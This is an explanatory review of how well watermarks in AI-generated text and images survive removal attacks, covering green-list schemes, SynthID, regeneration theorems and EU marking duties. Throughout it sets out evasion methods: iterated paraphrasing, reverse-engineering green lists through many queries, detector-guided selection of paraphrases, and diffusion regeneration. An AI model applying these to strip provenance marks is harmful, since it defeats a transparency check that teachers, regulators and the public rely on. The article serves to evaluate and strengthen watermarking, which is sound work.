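# How well watermarks in AI-generated text and images survive removal attacks

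## How watermarks are embedded, detected and tested

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer places in the text or images its generative AI model produces. A detector, usually one that holds a secret key, can find the signal later. Developers and regulators hope watermarks will help to trace fake news, expose cheating in coursework and keep machine-written text out of the data used to train new models. For these uses, the signal has to survive ordinary changes, such as a student rewording a paragraph or a website compressing a picture. It also has to survive removal attacks, which are deliberate changes meant to make the detector miss the signal while the content stays usable. For example, someone who wants to hide where a text came from may run it through a second AI system.

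### Where a language model has a free choice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

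A text watermark is embedded in that random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes a version of the SynthID-Text method explained below, gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and the reader won't care which. Ordinarily, a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine it instead. The key has no effect when only one word fits, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia" in a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work.

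Entropy measures this freedom. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and close to zero when one token takes nearly all of it. Computer code, quotations and sums have low entropy, so they carry little watermark even before anyone edits them. Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. A detection rate measured on a small model may therefore be too high for a large one.

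### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme against which most later work compares itself. In its keyed form it adds four operations to each step of writing:

1. A hash function combines the last few tokens with the secret key. Its output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. That output seeds a random number generator, which marks a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
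3. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities. At the following position the preceding tokens are different, and so is the green list.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the draw by *e* to the power δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If γ = 0.25 and all tokens are equally likely, this raises the chance of a green token from 25% to about 71%. But if a red token starts with a probability of 0.99, its probability falls only to about 0.93, even if every alternative is green. The bias therefore affects the choice more when many tokens are plausible than when one dominates. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a cruder "hard" version that banned red tokens outright, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

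Detection does not require the language model. The detector repeats the hashing at each position, rebuilds the green list and counts how many tokens fall on it. Someone writing without the key should land on green about a fraction γ of the time. The z-score expresses how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. For example, with γ = 0.25, a 200-token text would have about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1. If it has 100, then z = (100 − 50)/6.1 ≈ 8.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

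By the same arithmetic, a 200-token text needs 75 green tokens to reach the threshold, so edits would have to turn 26 of its 100 green tokens red before the detector missed it. For a constant share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so shorter texts can withstand fewer edits. A 50-token passage that is also half green scores only 4.1, and losing a single green token would put it below the threshold.

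In tests on about 500 news-style texts per setting, each 200 tokens long and written by the small open model OPT-1.3B, the detector caught 99.4% of watermarked texts with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, and 72.9% with δ = 1. Neither setting produced a false alarm, though 500 texts are far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000. The missed texts were mostly low-entropy, such as a news story that the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word. Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name many times will collect green tokens by accident. Counting each repeated pair only once corrects for this.

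The number of preceding tokens that go into the hash directly affects how easily the watermark can be removed. With only one, an attacker could collect a large amount of watermarked text, tabulate which tokens tend to follow which, and work out much of the green lists. Hashing a longer window of tokens makes that impractical, but it also makes the signal more fragile, because changing one token scrambles the green lists at every later position whose window includes it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that with a window of five and γ = 0.5, one changed token adds about 2.5 red tokens on average. They advise a window of two or three for the plain form of the scheme.

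### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature*, keeps the keyed hash, with a window of four tokens, but replaces the green list with a tournament. The hash gives each candidate token a set of g-values, which are pseudorandom scores of 0 or 1. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, compares them in pairs, and keeps the one with the higher g-value from each pair.

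The simplest tournament has one layer and two candidates. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" a probability of 0.4. The software draws twice, and may draw the same word both times. If the two words have equal g-values, a coin toss decides between them. If "overcast" has a g-value of 0 and "grey" has 1, "overcast" can win only when both draws produce it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The four possible cases are equally likely over the choice of key:

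| g-value of "overcast" | g-value of "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" | Average g-value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Averaged over keys, each word appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion and prove it for any tournament with two competitors per match. The watermark shows up in the last column, where the winning word's g-value averages 0.62 instead of the 0.5 expected in unwatermarked text. Over 200 choices like this one, the mean would be about 3.4 standard deviations above 0.5. If the two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the average would be only 0.505, again because low-entropy choices carry little of the watermark.

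The full method repeats the contest in layers, each with its own g-values. With three layers, eight candidates become four, then two, then one. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates for each token, so a practical implementation works on the probabilities directly. Each layer uses up some of the available entropy, and later layers add less and less. The method also skips the watermark wherever a window of four tokens has already occurred in the response, since reusing a seed can push a model into repetitive loops. A developer who cares more about detection than quality can put more than two candidates in each contest, which strengthens the signal but distorts the text.

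The simplest detector averages the g-values across all tokens and layers and compares the result with a threshold. The Bayesian detector, which Dathathri and colleagues used for most of their experiments, learns from examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text and estimates the probability that a new text carries the watermark. Results from the two detectors are not interchangeable. The Bayesian detector performs better, but *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) points out that it needs training data and gives a looser statistical guarantee. Because its unwatermarked examples come from human writers, it also learns to detect the style of the particular model as well as the watermark.

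Google tested how its watermark affected user ratings in the Gemini chatbot by sending a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google then deployed the watermark in Gemini. The test is strong evidence that the watermark does not reduce the quality of the text, but it did not measure detection. The published detection rates come from smaller open models, Gemma and Mistral, answering questions that require an explanation of several sentences.

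### Two families of image watermark

Images have far more room for a signal than text, because slight changes to thousands of pixels are invisible. One family of methods adds the signal to a finished picture. Developers train two neural networks together, an encoder that alters the pixels slightly and a detector that recovers the signal. During training, they crop, compress or otherwise distort the encoder's images before passing them to the detector, so that the encoder learns to embed signals that survive such changes. Google DeepMind's image watermark is one of these methods. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes it as independent of the generating model, so one system can mark pictures from any generator, but it must meet strict limits on visible change and computing time.

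The other family works only with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. The developer hides a keyed pattern in the starting noise. The picture's overall composition develops from that noise, and nothing is added to the finished picture. To check an image, the detector runs the process approximately in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern. An attack that erases a signal in fine pixel detail may leave a signal in the composition readable, and vice versa, because the two have different weak points.

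### How researchers measure robustness

Every detector turns a text or image into a score and flags whatever lies above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of watermarked items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Dathathri and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of a large set of human-written answers scored above it, then reported the true positive rate at that threshold.

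A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. Suppose that unwatermarked texts have z-scores averaging 0, that an attack has pushed watermarked texts down to an average of 2, and that both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The detection rate after the attack then depends almost entirely on where the researcher puts the threshold:

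| Threshold | False positive rate | Attacked texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| z > 1.28 | 10% | 76% |
| z > 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| z > 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% |
| z > 4 | 0.003% | 2% |

For the same texts, one paper could report that the watermark mostly survived and another that the attack destroyed it, depending on the threshold each used. A university that checks 10,000 essays written by students without AI would wrongly flag 1,000 at the first threshold, 100 at the second and 10 at the third.

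Many papers report AUROC instead, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked item scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example above, AUROC is 0.92, even though a cautious detector would miss the watermark 98% of the time. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Jovanović and colleagues call it a poor measure for this reason, and report results at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

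Researchers also need to report the length of the text they tested, since a result for 1,000 tokens is weak evidence about a 100-token comment. They need to report the quality of the text after the attack as well, because replacing an essay with random words removes any watermark but destroys the essay. Jovanović and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the detector misses the text and it scores as a good paraphrase of the original on an automatic similarity measure. Studies without such a check can overstate how easy removal is.

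How much an attack weakens a watermark also depends on what the attacker knows. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text from the hard version of their scheme, in which every token is green, and an attacker who changes 200 tokens. An attacker who knows the green lists can make each change turn two positions red, which leaves 600 green tokens and a z-score of about 6.3. An attacker who does not know them turns about 200 positions red, and z stays near 19. The detector flags the text in both cases, but the example favours the watermark, because text from the softer scheme starts with many red tokens and a paraphrase changes far more than a fifth of the words. Real attackers fall between these extremes. Some have only an ordinary paraphrasing tool. Others first send the watermarked model thousands of queries to learn which tokens its key favours, or have access to the detector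 and can keep editing the text until the detector no longer flags it.

### The European marking duty

Robustness has also been a legal requirement in the European Union since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

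The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can meet the duty. Marks should withstand ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must also assess deliberate attacks, including removal and regeneration, and choose which threats are plausible for their product.

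The Code's robustness requirement applies to all of a provider's marking methods together. For images, that generally means at least two, a watermark and digitally signed metadata, so that one may compensate for the other's weakness. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough to comply. The Code requires a watermark on plain text longer than 200 tokens but allows it to be less reliable than on very long text. Providers may restrict the text detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

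However, it sets no maximum error rate and no false positive rate at which to measure detection. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own benchmarks. Two companies could both report that their watermarks survive paraphrasing, but if one tested at a false positive rate of 10% and the other at 0.1%, a regulator could not tell from the detection rates which watermark was stronger.

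## What editing and paraphrasing do to text watermarks

Editing usually weakens a text watermark without erasing it, so the detector needs more text to reach the same confidence. The amount of extra text depends on how many words change and how many preceding tokens the scheme hashes.

### How edits dilute the signal

In a green-list scheme that hashes the last *h* tokens, replacing one token affects its own position and the next *h*. The tokens at those positions are then green only at the chance rate. An editor without the key can lower the green count towards the chance level but not, on average, below it. The remaining signal comes from runs of *h* + 1 consecutive tokens that the editor did not change.

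Suppose someone replaces one token in five at random positions. With a window of one, a position keeps its colour if two neighbouring tokens both survive, which happens 64% of the time (0.8²). With a window of four, as in SynthID-Text, five tokens in a row must survive, which happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the editor replaces half the tokens, these shares fall to 25% and 3%. Real paraphrases damage the watermark less than this, because people and models tend to keep names and stock phrases whole.

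The 200-token text from the previous section had 100 green tokens, 50 more than expected by chance, and a z-score of 8.2. If 30% of that surplus survives a paraphrase, 65 green tokens remain and z falls to 15/6.1 ≈ 2.4, below the threshold of 4. An 800-token text with the same initial share of green tokens and the same survival rate would have 260 green tokens against an expected 200, with a standard deviation of 12.2, so z would be about 4.9 and the detector would still catch it.

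The inventors of the green-list scheme worked out the general rule in a follow-up study. If green tokens are still a fraction ε more common than chance, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, calculate that the detector reaches a given z-score after

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens. In the example ε is 0.3, so reaching z = 4 takes about 530 tokens. Because ε is squared, a paraphraser who removes half of the remaining surplus quadruples the requirement to about 2,100 tokens, or some 1,600 English words.

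Pasting watermarked text into a longer human document dilutes the signal while leaving its token windows intact. If 150 watermarked tokens, half of them green, sit inside a 600-token document, the whole document has a z-score of about 3.5, compared with 7.1 for the passage alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when a quarter of a document carried the watermark, AUROC fell below 0.7 at 200 tokens and below 0.85 at 600. They therefore built a detector that searches for the span with the highest z-score, which did much better when only a tenth of the text was watermarked. The search also picks up chance runs of green tokens in human writing, so it needs a higher threshold.

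### How many tokens to hash

By the arithmetic above, a short window is better, but it is also easier to reverse-engineer. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, queried a model with a one-token window a million times and estimated its green lists for 181 common words. People using those lists could write text that the detector mistook for the model's own. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, meaning the forgeries nearly always outscored genuine watermarked text.

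One compromise is to hash each of the preceding tokens separately and use only the smallest value. If an edit changes two tokens in a window of four, there is an even chance that the smallest value came from one of the other two, which leaves the green list unchanged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that this method withstood paraphrasing better than the original hash at the same window length, but made the text more repetitive.

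A later study, *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that false alarms are a second drawback. It tested detectors on a million unwatermarked texts at a threshold that should have produced ten false alarms. The original scheme with a one-token window produced exactly ten, but SelfHash, a four-token variant that uses the smallest-value method, produced 136. A university or court that relied on SelfHash's theoretical error rate would underestimate false alarms by a factor of more than ten.

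### The first paraphrasing tests

In the follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recruited 14 graduate students to remove the watermark from answers to everyday questions by rewriting them, while keeping the length and meaning. The students knew about the watermark but did not have the key, and the best performers won $100 gift certificates. All of them produced good paraphrases by an automatic similarity measure, but the watermark still became detectable after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

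The students removed more of the watermark signal than either model tested. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model. On 200-token texts, the models lowered AUROC from almost 1 to between 0.85 and 0.95. On 600-token texts, AUROC stayed above 0.9, although GPT-3.5 often halved the text's length. Most of these tests used a one-token window, the length at which the watermark best survives editing.

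Sadasivan and colleagues tested repeated paraphrasing on 1,000 watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. They fed each paraphrase back into the paraphraser for up to five rounds and measured detection at a false positive rate of 1%. Human raters scored how well the paraphrases kept the original content on a scale of 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

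| Rounds | Passages detected | Content rated 4 or 5 (Dipper / Llama 2) | Perplexity (Dipper / Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | – | 5.2 |
| 1 | 80.7% with Dipper, 54.6% with Llama 2 | 70% / 92% | 7.7 / 8.1 |
| 2 | below 50% | 77% / 85% | 7.8 / 9.3 |
| 5 | below 20% | 61% / 80% | 8.7 / 10.5 |

Repeated paraphrasing lowered the quality of the text modestly. After five rounds, a question-answering model still answered 95.5% to 97% of questions correctly from the paraphrases, compared with 97% from the originals. But only about a third of the paraphrases received a perfect score for content, so someone who needed a faithful text would need to check and repair many of them. For passages of 50 or 100 tokens, repeated paraphrasing left the detector no better than guessing.

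Attackers evaded detection even more often when they could consult the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues cut detection from 99.8% to 4.0% by choosing the version of each passage that the detector scored lowest.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The more optimistic one gave the detector more text and mostly reported AUROC, while the other fixed the length at 300 tokens, repeated the attack and reported detection at a low false positive rate. If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked texts are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to detecting only about 30% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A practical detector could therefore still miss most machine-paraphrased texts, even given the more optimistic study's results.

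Instead of watermarking, a provider can store every output and search the archive for matches. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, this method matched or beat the watermark against machine paraphrase but did worse when the text was pasted into a longer document. Sadasivan and colleagues found that five rounds of paraphrasing cut its accuracy from 100% to below 60%. The method also requires the provider to keep users' conversations.

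### Paraphrasing with a 2026 model

VOW is a green-list watermark that lets an organisation check a text for the watermark without showing the text to the provider. Luan and colleagues compared its robustness with that of five other schemes, including the original green-list method and SelfHash. They attacked 500 watermarked answers from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by replacing words with synonyms and by having GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase the answers.

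When the attack replaced 30% of eligible words with synonyms, VOW and both green-list variants still detected more than 85% of texts, given enough tokens, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Paraphrasing was far more damaging, and none of the six schemes remained reliably detectable after it. VOW detected fewer than 10% of the texts reworded by either model, whether its window was one, two or four tokens long. The remaining signal was strongest with a one-token window and almost absent with a four-token window, as expected from the dilution argument.

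Luan and colleagues paraphrased with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the same method as the 2023 study, and still measured lower AUROC for the same watermarks, so a better paraphraser doesn't explain the result. The model that generated the original text may be part of the reason. The earlier machine-paraphrase tests used a base version of Llama, which only continues text, whereas Luan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has had further training to follow instructions. Such training can reduce entropy, which leaves less watermark signal even before paraphrasing. If that is the cause, the newer result is the better guide to commercial chatbots, which also have this training.

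### Tests of SynthID-Text

Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text, which was not among those six schemes, in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*. They used 200 watermarked and 200 human-written texts, each 200 tokens long, and detection was perfect before editing. For each attack, they chose the detection threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of watermarked texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

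| Change to the text | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, nominally 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% | 0.88 |
| Light paraphrase with Dipper, some reordering | 89.5% | 23% | 0.84 |
| Translation into Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% | 0.82 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.71 |
| Pasting into ten times as much human text | 99.5% | 53% | 0.79 |

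The F1 scores overstate how well the watermark survived. With equal numbers of watermarked and human texts, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. The pasted texts score 0.79, but only at a threshold that also flags more than half of the human writing. For paraphrased texts, the detector catches 89.5% with a false positive rate of 23%, which is too high for a teacher to rely on. A stricter threshold would catch fewer of them.

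The synonym result is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the edits must have changed far fewer than 70% of tokens. With a four-token window, replacing 70% of tokens at random would leave about one in 400 five-token runs intact, and the signal would vanish. The procedure hid a word and inserted a language model's top guess, which may often have been the original word.

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that its best attack on SynthID-Text, paraphrasing with a model called Pegasus, removed the watermark from only 14% of 100 texts. The paper counts a removal as successful when the average g-value falls below 0.5. But unwatermarked texts in the same experiment averaged 0.501, with a median of 0.500, so about half of them would count as still watermarked. The 14% figure therefore greatly understates how often a usable detector would miss the paraphrased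 texts.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough correction. If the scores follow normal distributions, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would lie at about 0.522, and the results would look like this:

| Change to the text | Counted as removed | Average g-value | Estimated share missed at 1% false positives | Grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.563 | 1% | 2.3 |
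| Paraphrase with BART | 3% | 0.544 | 17% | 0.9 |
| Paraphrase with Pegasus | 14% | 0.538 | 34% | 0.1 |
| Translation into German and back | 2% | 0.526 | 38% | 2.2 |
| Swapping words | 9% | 0.512 | 87% | 9.9 |
| Replacing synonyms | 11% | 0.510 | 91% | 24.4 |

The correction changes the ranking as well as the rates. Crude word-level changes weakened the signal most but filled the text with errors. Translation and paraphrasing kept the writing readable and still let perhaps a sixth to two-fifths of the texts escape detection. The estimate for Pegasus is the least certain because the scores of Pegasus outputs varied four times as much as those of unwatermarked text. Very short outputs would cause that much variation and would also need a higher threshold, so the true share missed could be larger.

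Both studies describe detection by the simple average of g-values. Google's Bayesian detector might recover some of these losses. Some output is hard to detect even without editing. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection was close to chance on computer code.

### Watermarks tied to meaning

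Paraphrasing works because it changes the words that the hash depends on. Some designers have responded by making the watermark depend on meaning instead. SynGuard, which Han and colleagues propose in the same paper, favours certain next tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text, as computed by a second neural network. Passages with similar meanings should favour similar tokens, so a reworded text should keep part of the signal. SynGuard adds this signal to the ordinary SynthID-Text signal, and its detector combines the two scores.

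Across the attacks, SynGuard raised F1 by an average of 11.1%. Under the light Dipper paraphrase with reordering, it caught 90% of texts with a false positive rate of 5%, while SynthID-Text caught about as many with a rate of 23%. Under the heaviest synonym replacement, SynGuard caught 96%, compared with 82% for SynthID-Text. Its false positive rate was still high, at 22.5%, when the watermarked text was pasted into ten times as much human text. SynGuard also took about twice as long to generate each text, 12.9 seconds compared with 6.1.

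Han and colleagues offer a proof that SynGuard survives any change that preserves meaning, but the proof assumes much of what it needs to show. It accepts that rewording reduces the SynthID part to chance, but assumes that the semantic network will still favour the paraphraser's new words because the context means nearly the same. That is plausible when a close synonym is swapped into the same sentence, but less so when a strong model has restructured the passage. The SynGuard tests used models with 1.3 billion parameters and mild paraphrasing, and VOW's comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna did not include a meaning-based scheme.

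### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, and has since added it to older ones. According to Anthropic, light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", while a rewrite that replaces every word will. This agrees with research on the open-source method but doesn't cover the edits in between. Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens Claude's version hashes. If it hashes four, as the published method does, scattered changes to a fifth of the words would remove about two-thirds of the signal.

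Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can make the watermark undetectable, and that short passages may not carry a reliable signal. On six older models, changing the default sampling settings can also weaken it. Conversely, a person's own essay will carry the watermark if Claude translates it, and may carry it if Claude edits it heavily, because the watermark is in the words Claude chooses.

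None of these statements includes a detection rate. Within a week of the announcement, a tool whose makers claimed it could remove the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, although Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody had published evidence that it worked. Neither its makers nor its critics could check, because they had no detector.

Outsiders have tried to detect text watermarks without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude models to write a number and then choose one of four words, to see whether the number influenced the choice, as it would under a keyed-hash watermark. A published version of the test found no such influence in ten configurations. A redesigned version found a clear shift in Claude Fable 5.1's choices, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and the refusal rate varied by number, so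 the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. The audit did not test edited text.

Anthropic has since opened a detector in private preview, and regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations can apply to use it. Most people still cannot check a text, as Stellman pointed out in late November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026). Nemecek and colleagues argue that a proper robustness test needs a detector that reports a confidence score, since a yes-or-no answer does not show how close an edited text came to the threshold. The same score would help an attacker pick the least detectable of several paraphrases, which is a reason to give it to vetted researchers but not to the public.

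## What editing and regeneration do to image watermarks

The best image watermarks survive ordinary editing far better than text watermarks survive paraphrasing. Regeneration, in which a generative model rebuilds a similar-looking version of a picture, is a much greater threat than ordinary edits. It removes most watermarks made of invisible pixel changes, so designers have begun to put the signal in the picture's composition instead.

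### Ordinary edits

*SynthID-Image* describes a test on 10,000 photographs with 30 edits anyone can make on a phone or computer, such as rotating, cropping, compressing, applying colour filters and overlaying text. The test compared SynthID-O, a version of the watermark that Google offers to partners, with seven other models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O's detector caught 99.98% of the edited images, and the next best caught 90.6%. With every edit at its most severe, they caught 99.7% and 83.4%.

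Other watermarks often withstand most edits but fail on one or two. StegaStamp, an older research watermark, survived added noise every time, but its detector caught only about 25% of images after rotation, cropping and similar changes. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RingID watermark survived rotation and compression almost perfectly, but its detector caught only 5.5% of images cropped to three-quarters of their area and rescaled.

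Training on edited images can close such gaps. The detector for SERUM, a watermark described below, detected 15% of rotated images after training only on unedited images, and 99% after training on edited ones as well. These rates are somewhat inflated because Kociszewski and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of edit. A deployed detector must use one threshold for all images, and *SynthID-Image* warns that separate thresholds can make a watermark look more robust than it is.

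### Why regeneration limits every detector

In regeneration, an encoder turns the picture into a compact internal representation, the attacker adds random noise to that representation, and a generative model removes the noise and rebuilds the picture. The model can restore plausible hair or brickwork because it has learned what pictures usually look like, but it tends to leave out the watermark, which it has not learned.

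Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a limit on what any detector can recover after regeneration. Let Δ be the distance between the marked and unmarked versions of a picture, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The encoder multiplies this distance by at most L, so the two versions lie at most LΔ apart in the internal representation. Adding noise with standard deviation σ turns each version into a cloud of possible points. If σ is large compared with LΔ, the clouds mostly overlap, and no later step can separate them.

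The best possible detector then faces the same problem as someone deciding which of two bell curves a single number came from, when their averages are LΔ/σ standard deviations apart. This gives

highest true positive rate = Φ(LΔ/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At a false positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If the noise equals the watermark's shift, the ratio is 1 and the detector can catch at most Φ(−1.33), or about 9%, of marked images.

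| Watermark's shift divided by noise (LΔ/σ) | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 95% | 82% |

The limit applies even to a detector that holds the key and a copy of the original picture, but it is severe only when the noise is strong. At a ratio of 4, a detector could still catch up to 95% of marked images under the theorem. Removing a watermark in practice therefore depends on whether the model can rebuild a good picture from strong noise.

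A second theorem shows that if a model can restore a noisy unmarked picture to within a given distance of the original, it can usually do the same for the marked version, though with a higher chance of failure. For example, if the noise equals the watermark's shift and the model fails on the unmarked picture once in 10,000 attempts, it fails on the marked one at most 2.7% of the time. The attacker needs only a model that is good at cleaning up noisy pictures, not a special removal tool.

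Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures. Before the attack, the detectors identified every watermarked picture at a false positive rate of 1%. Regeneration removed more than 99% of the watermarks from three schemes, including the default watermark of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. The fourth, StegaStamp, was vulnerable only to diffusion models with heavy noise, which also did more damage to the picture.

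The theorem helps explain why StegaStamp lasted longer. By the published quality figures, its Δ was roughly 3.5 to 4.6 times that of the other three watermarks. If the encoder treats them all alike, an attacker needs that many times as much noise to reduce detection to the same level. However, StegaStamp's larger changes blurred the pictures noticeably, so the watermark was not truly invisible.

A designer might instead try to raise L by shaping the watermark so that a neural encoder amplifies it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could resist attacks that use such an encoder. But an attacker could add the noise directly to the pixels, where L is always 1.

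### Watermarks in the composition

The theorem is of little use against watermarks that change a picture's layout. When a developer hides a pattern in the starting noise of a diffusion model, the same prompt may produce a different street with different people in it. Users don't notice the change because they never see the unmarked version. But the marked picture is very far from the one the model would otherwise have made, so Δ is large, and noise strong enough to make the two indistinguishable would also destroy much of the content.

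Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring, an early watermark of this kind, resisted their attack, and they recommended that developers move towards such methods. But these watermarks depend on a particular generator, which is partly why Google adds its watermark to finished pictures instead.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues proved in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) that if a watermark makes only small changes to an image, its detector must miss many watermarked images after regeneration, raise many false alarms, or both. A robust watermark therefore has to change the image more. Saberi and colleagues also defeated some watermarks that make larger changes, by training a substitute for the detector and using it to find alterations that fooled the real one, although Zhao and colleagues point out that this requires many queries to the image generator.

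### Comparing attacks

In 2024 the WAVES benchmark gave researchers a common set of attacks, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference held a contest to remove invisible watermarks. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the winning system used regeneration to strip several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. UnMarker, published in 2025, instead alters the frequencies that make up a picture, which should disrupt a watermark even if the attacker doesn't know how it works.

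In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own attack, which weakens the statistical link between an image and the noise it could have been generated from. They used 100 images for each of nine watermarks. For the eight that carry a message in bits, they measured the share of bits the detector read correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For the ninth, Tree-Ring, they measured the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. The quality score is their own combination of standard measures.

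| Attack | Bits read correctly, average of eight watermarks | Tree-Ring images detected | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | – |
| UnMarker | 91.8% | 46% | 3.02 |
| Regeneration with an autoencoder | 80.2% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 78.8% | 78% | 3.78 |
| Regeneration as the next frame of a video | 57.5% | 0% | 1.58 |
| MarkNull | 53.1% | 43% | 3.93 |

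An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Simple regeneration of either kind had almost no effect on Gaussian Shading, a starting-noise watermark. Its detector still read more than 98% of the bits. UnMarker left more than 90% of bits readable in six of the eight watermarks and took over 700 seconds per image. Next-frame regeneration removed watermarks far more effectively, but it moved objects in the image and had by far the lowest quality score.

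MarkNull's average bit accuracy of 53.1% makes removal look more complete than it was. The average combines 65% for one watermark with about 42% for two others. Cao and colleagues explain, when discussing video watermarks, that an accuracy well below 50% means the attack has inverted bits rather than erased them, so a defender can recover the message by flipping the decoded bits. An accuracy of 65% can also be enough for detection. Zhao and colleagues required 59 correct bits out of 96, or 61%, for a false positive rate of 1%.

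### SynthID-Image under attack

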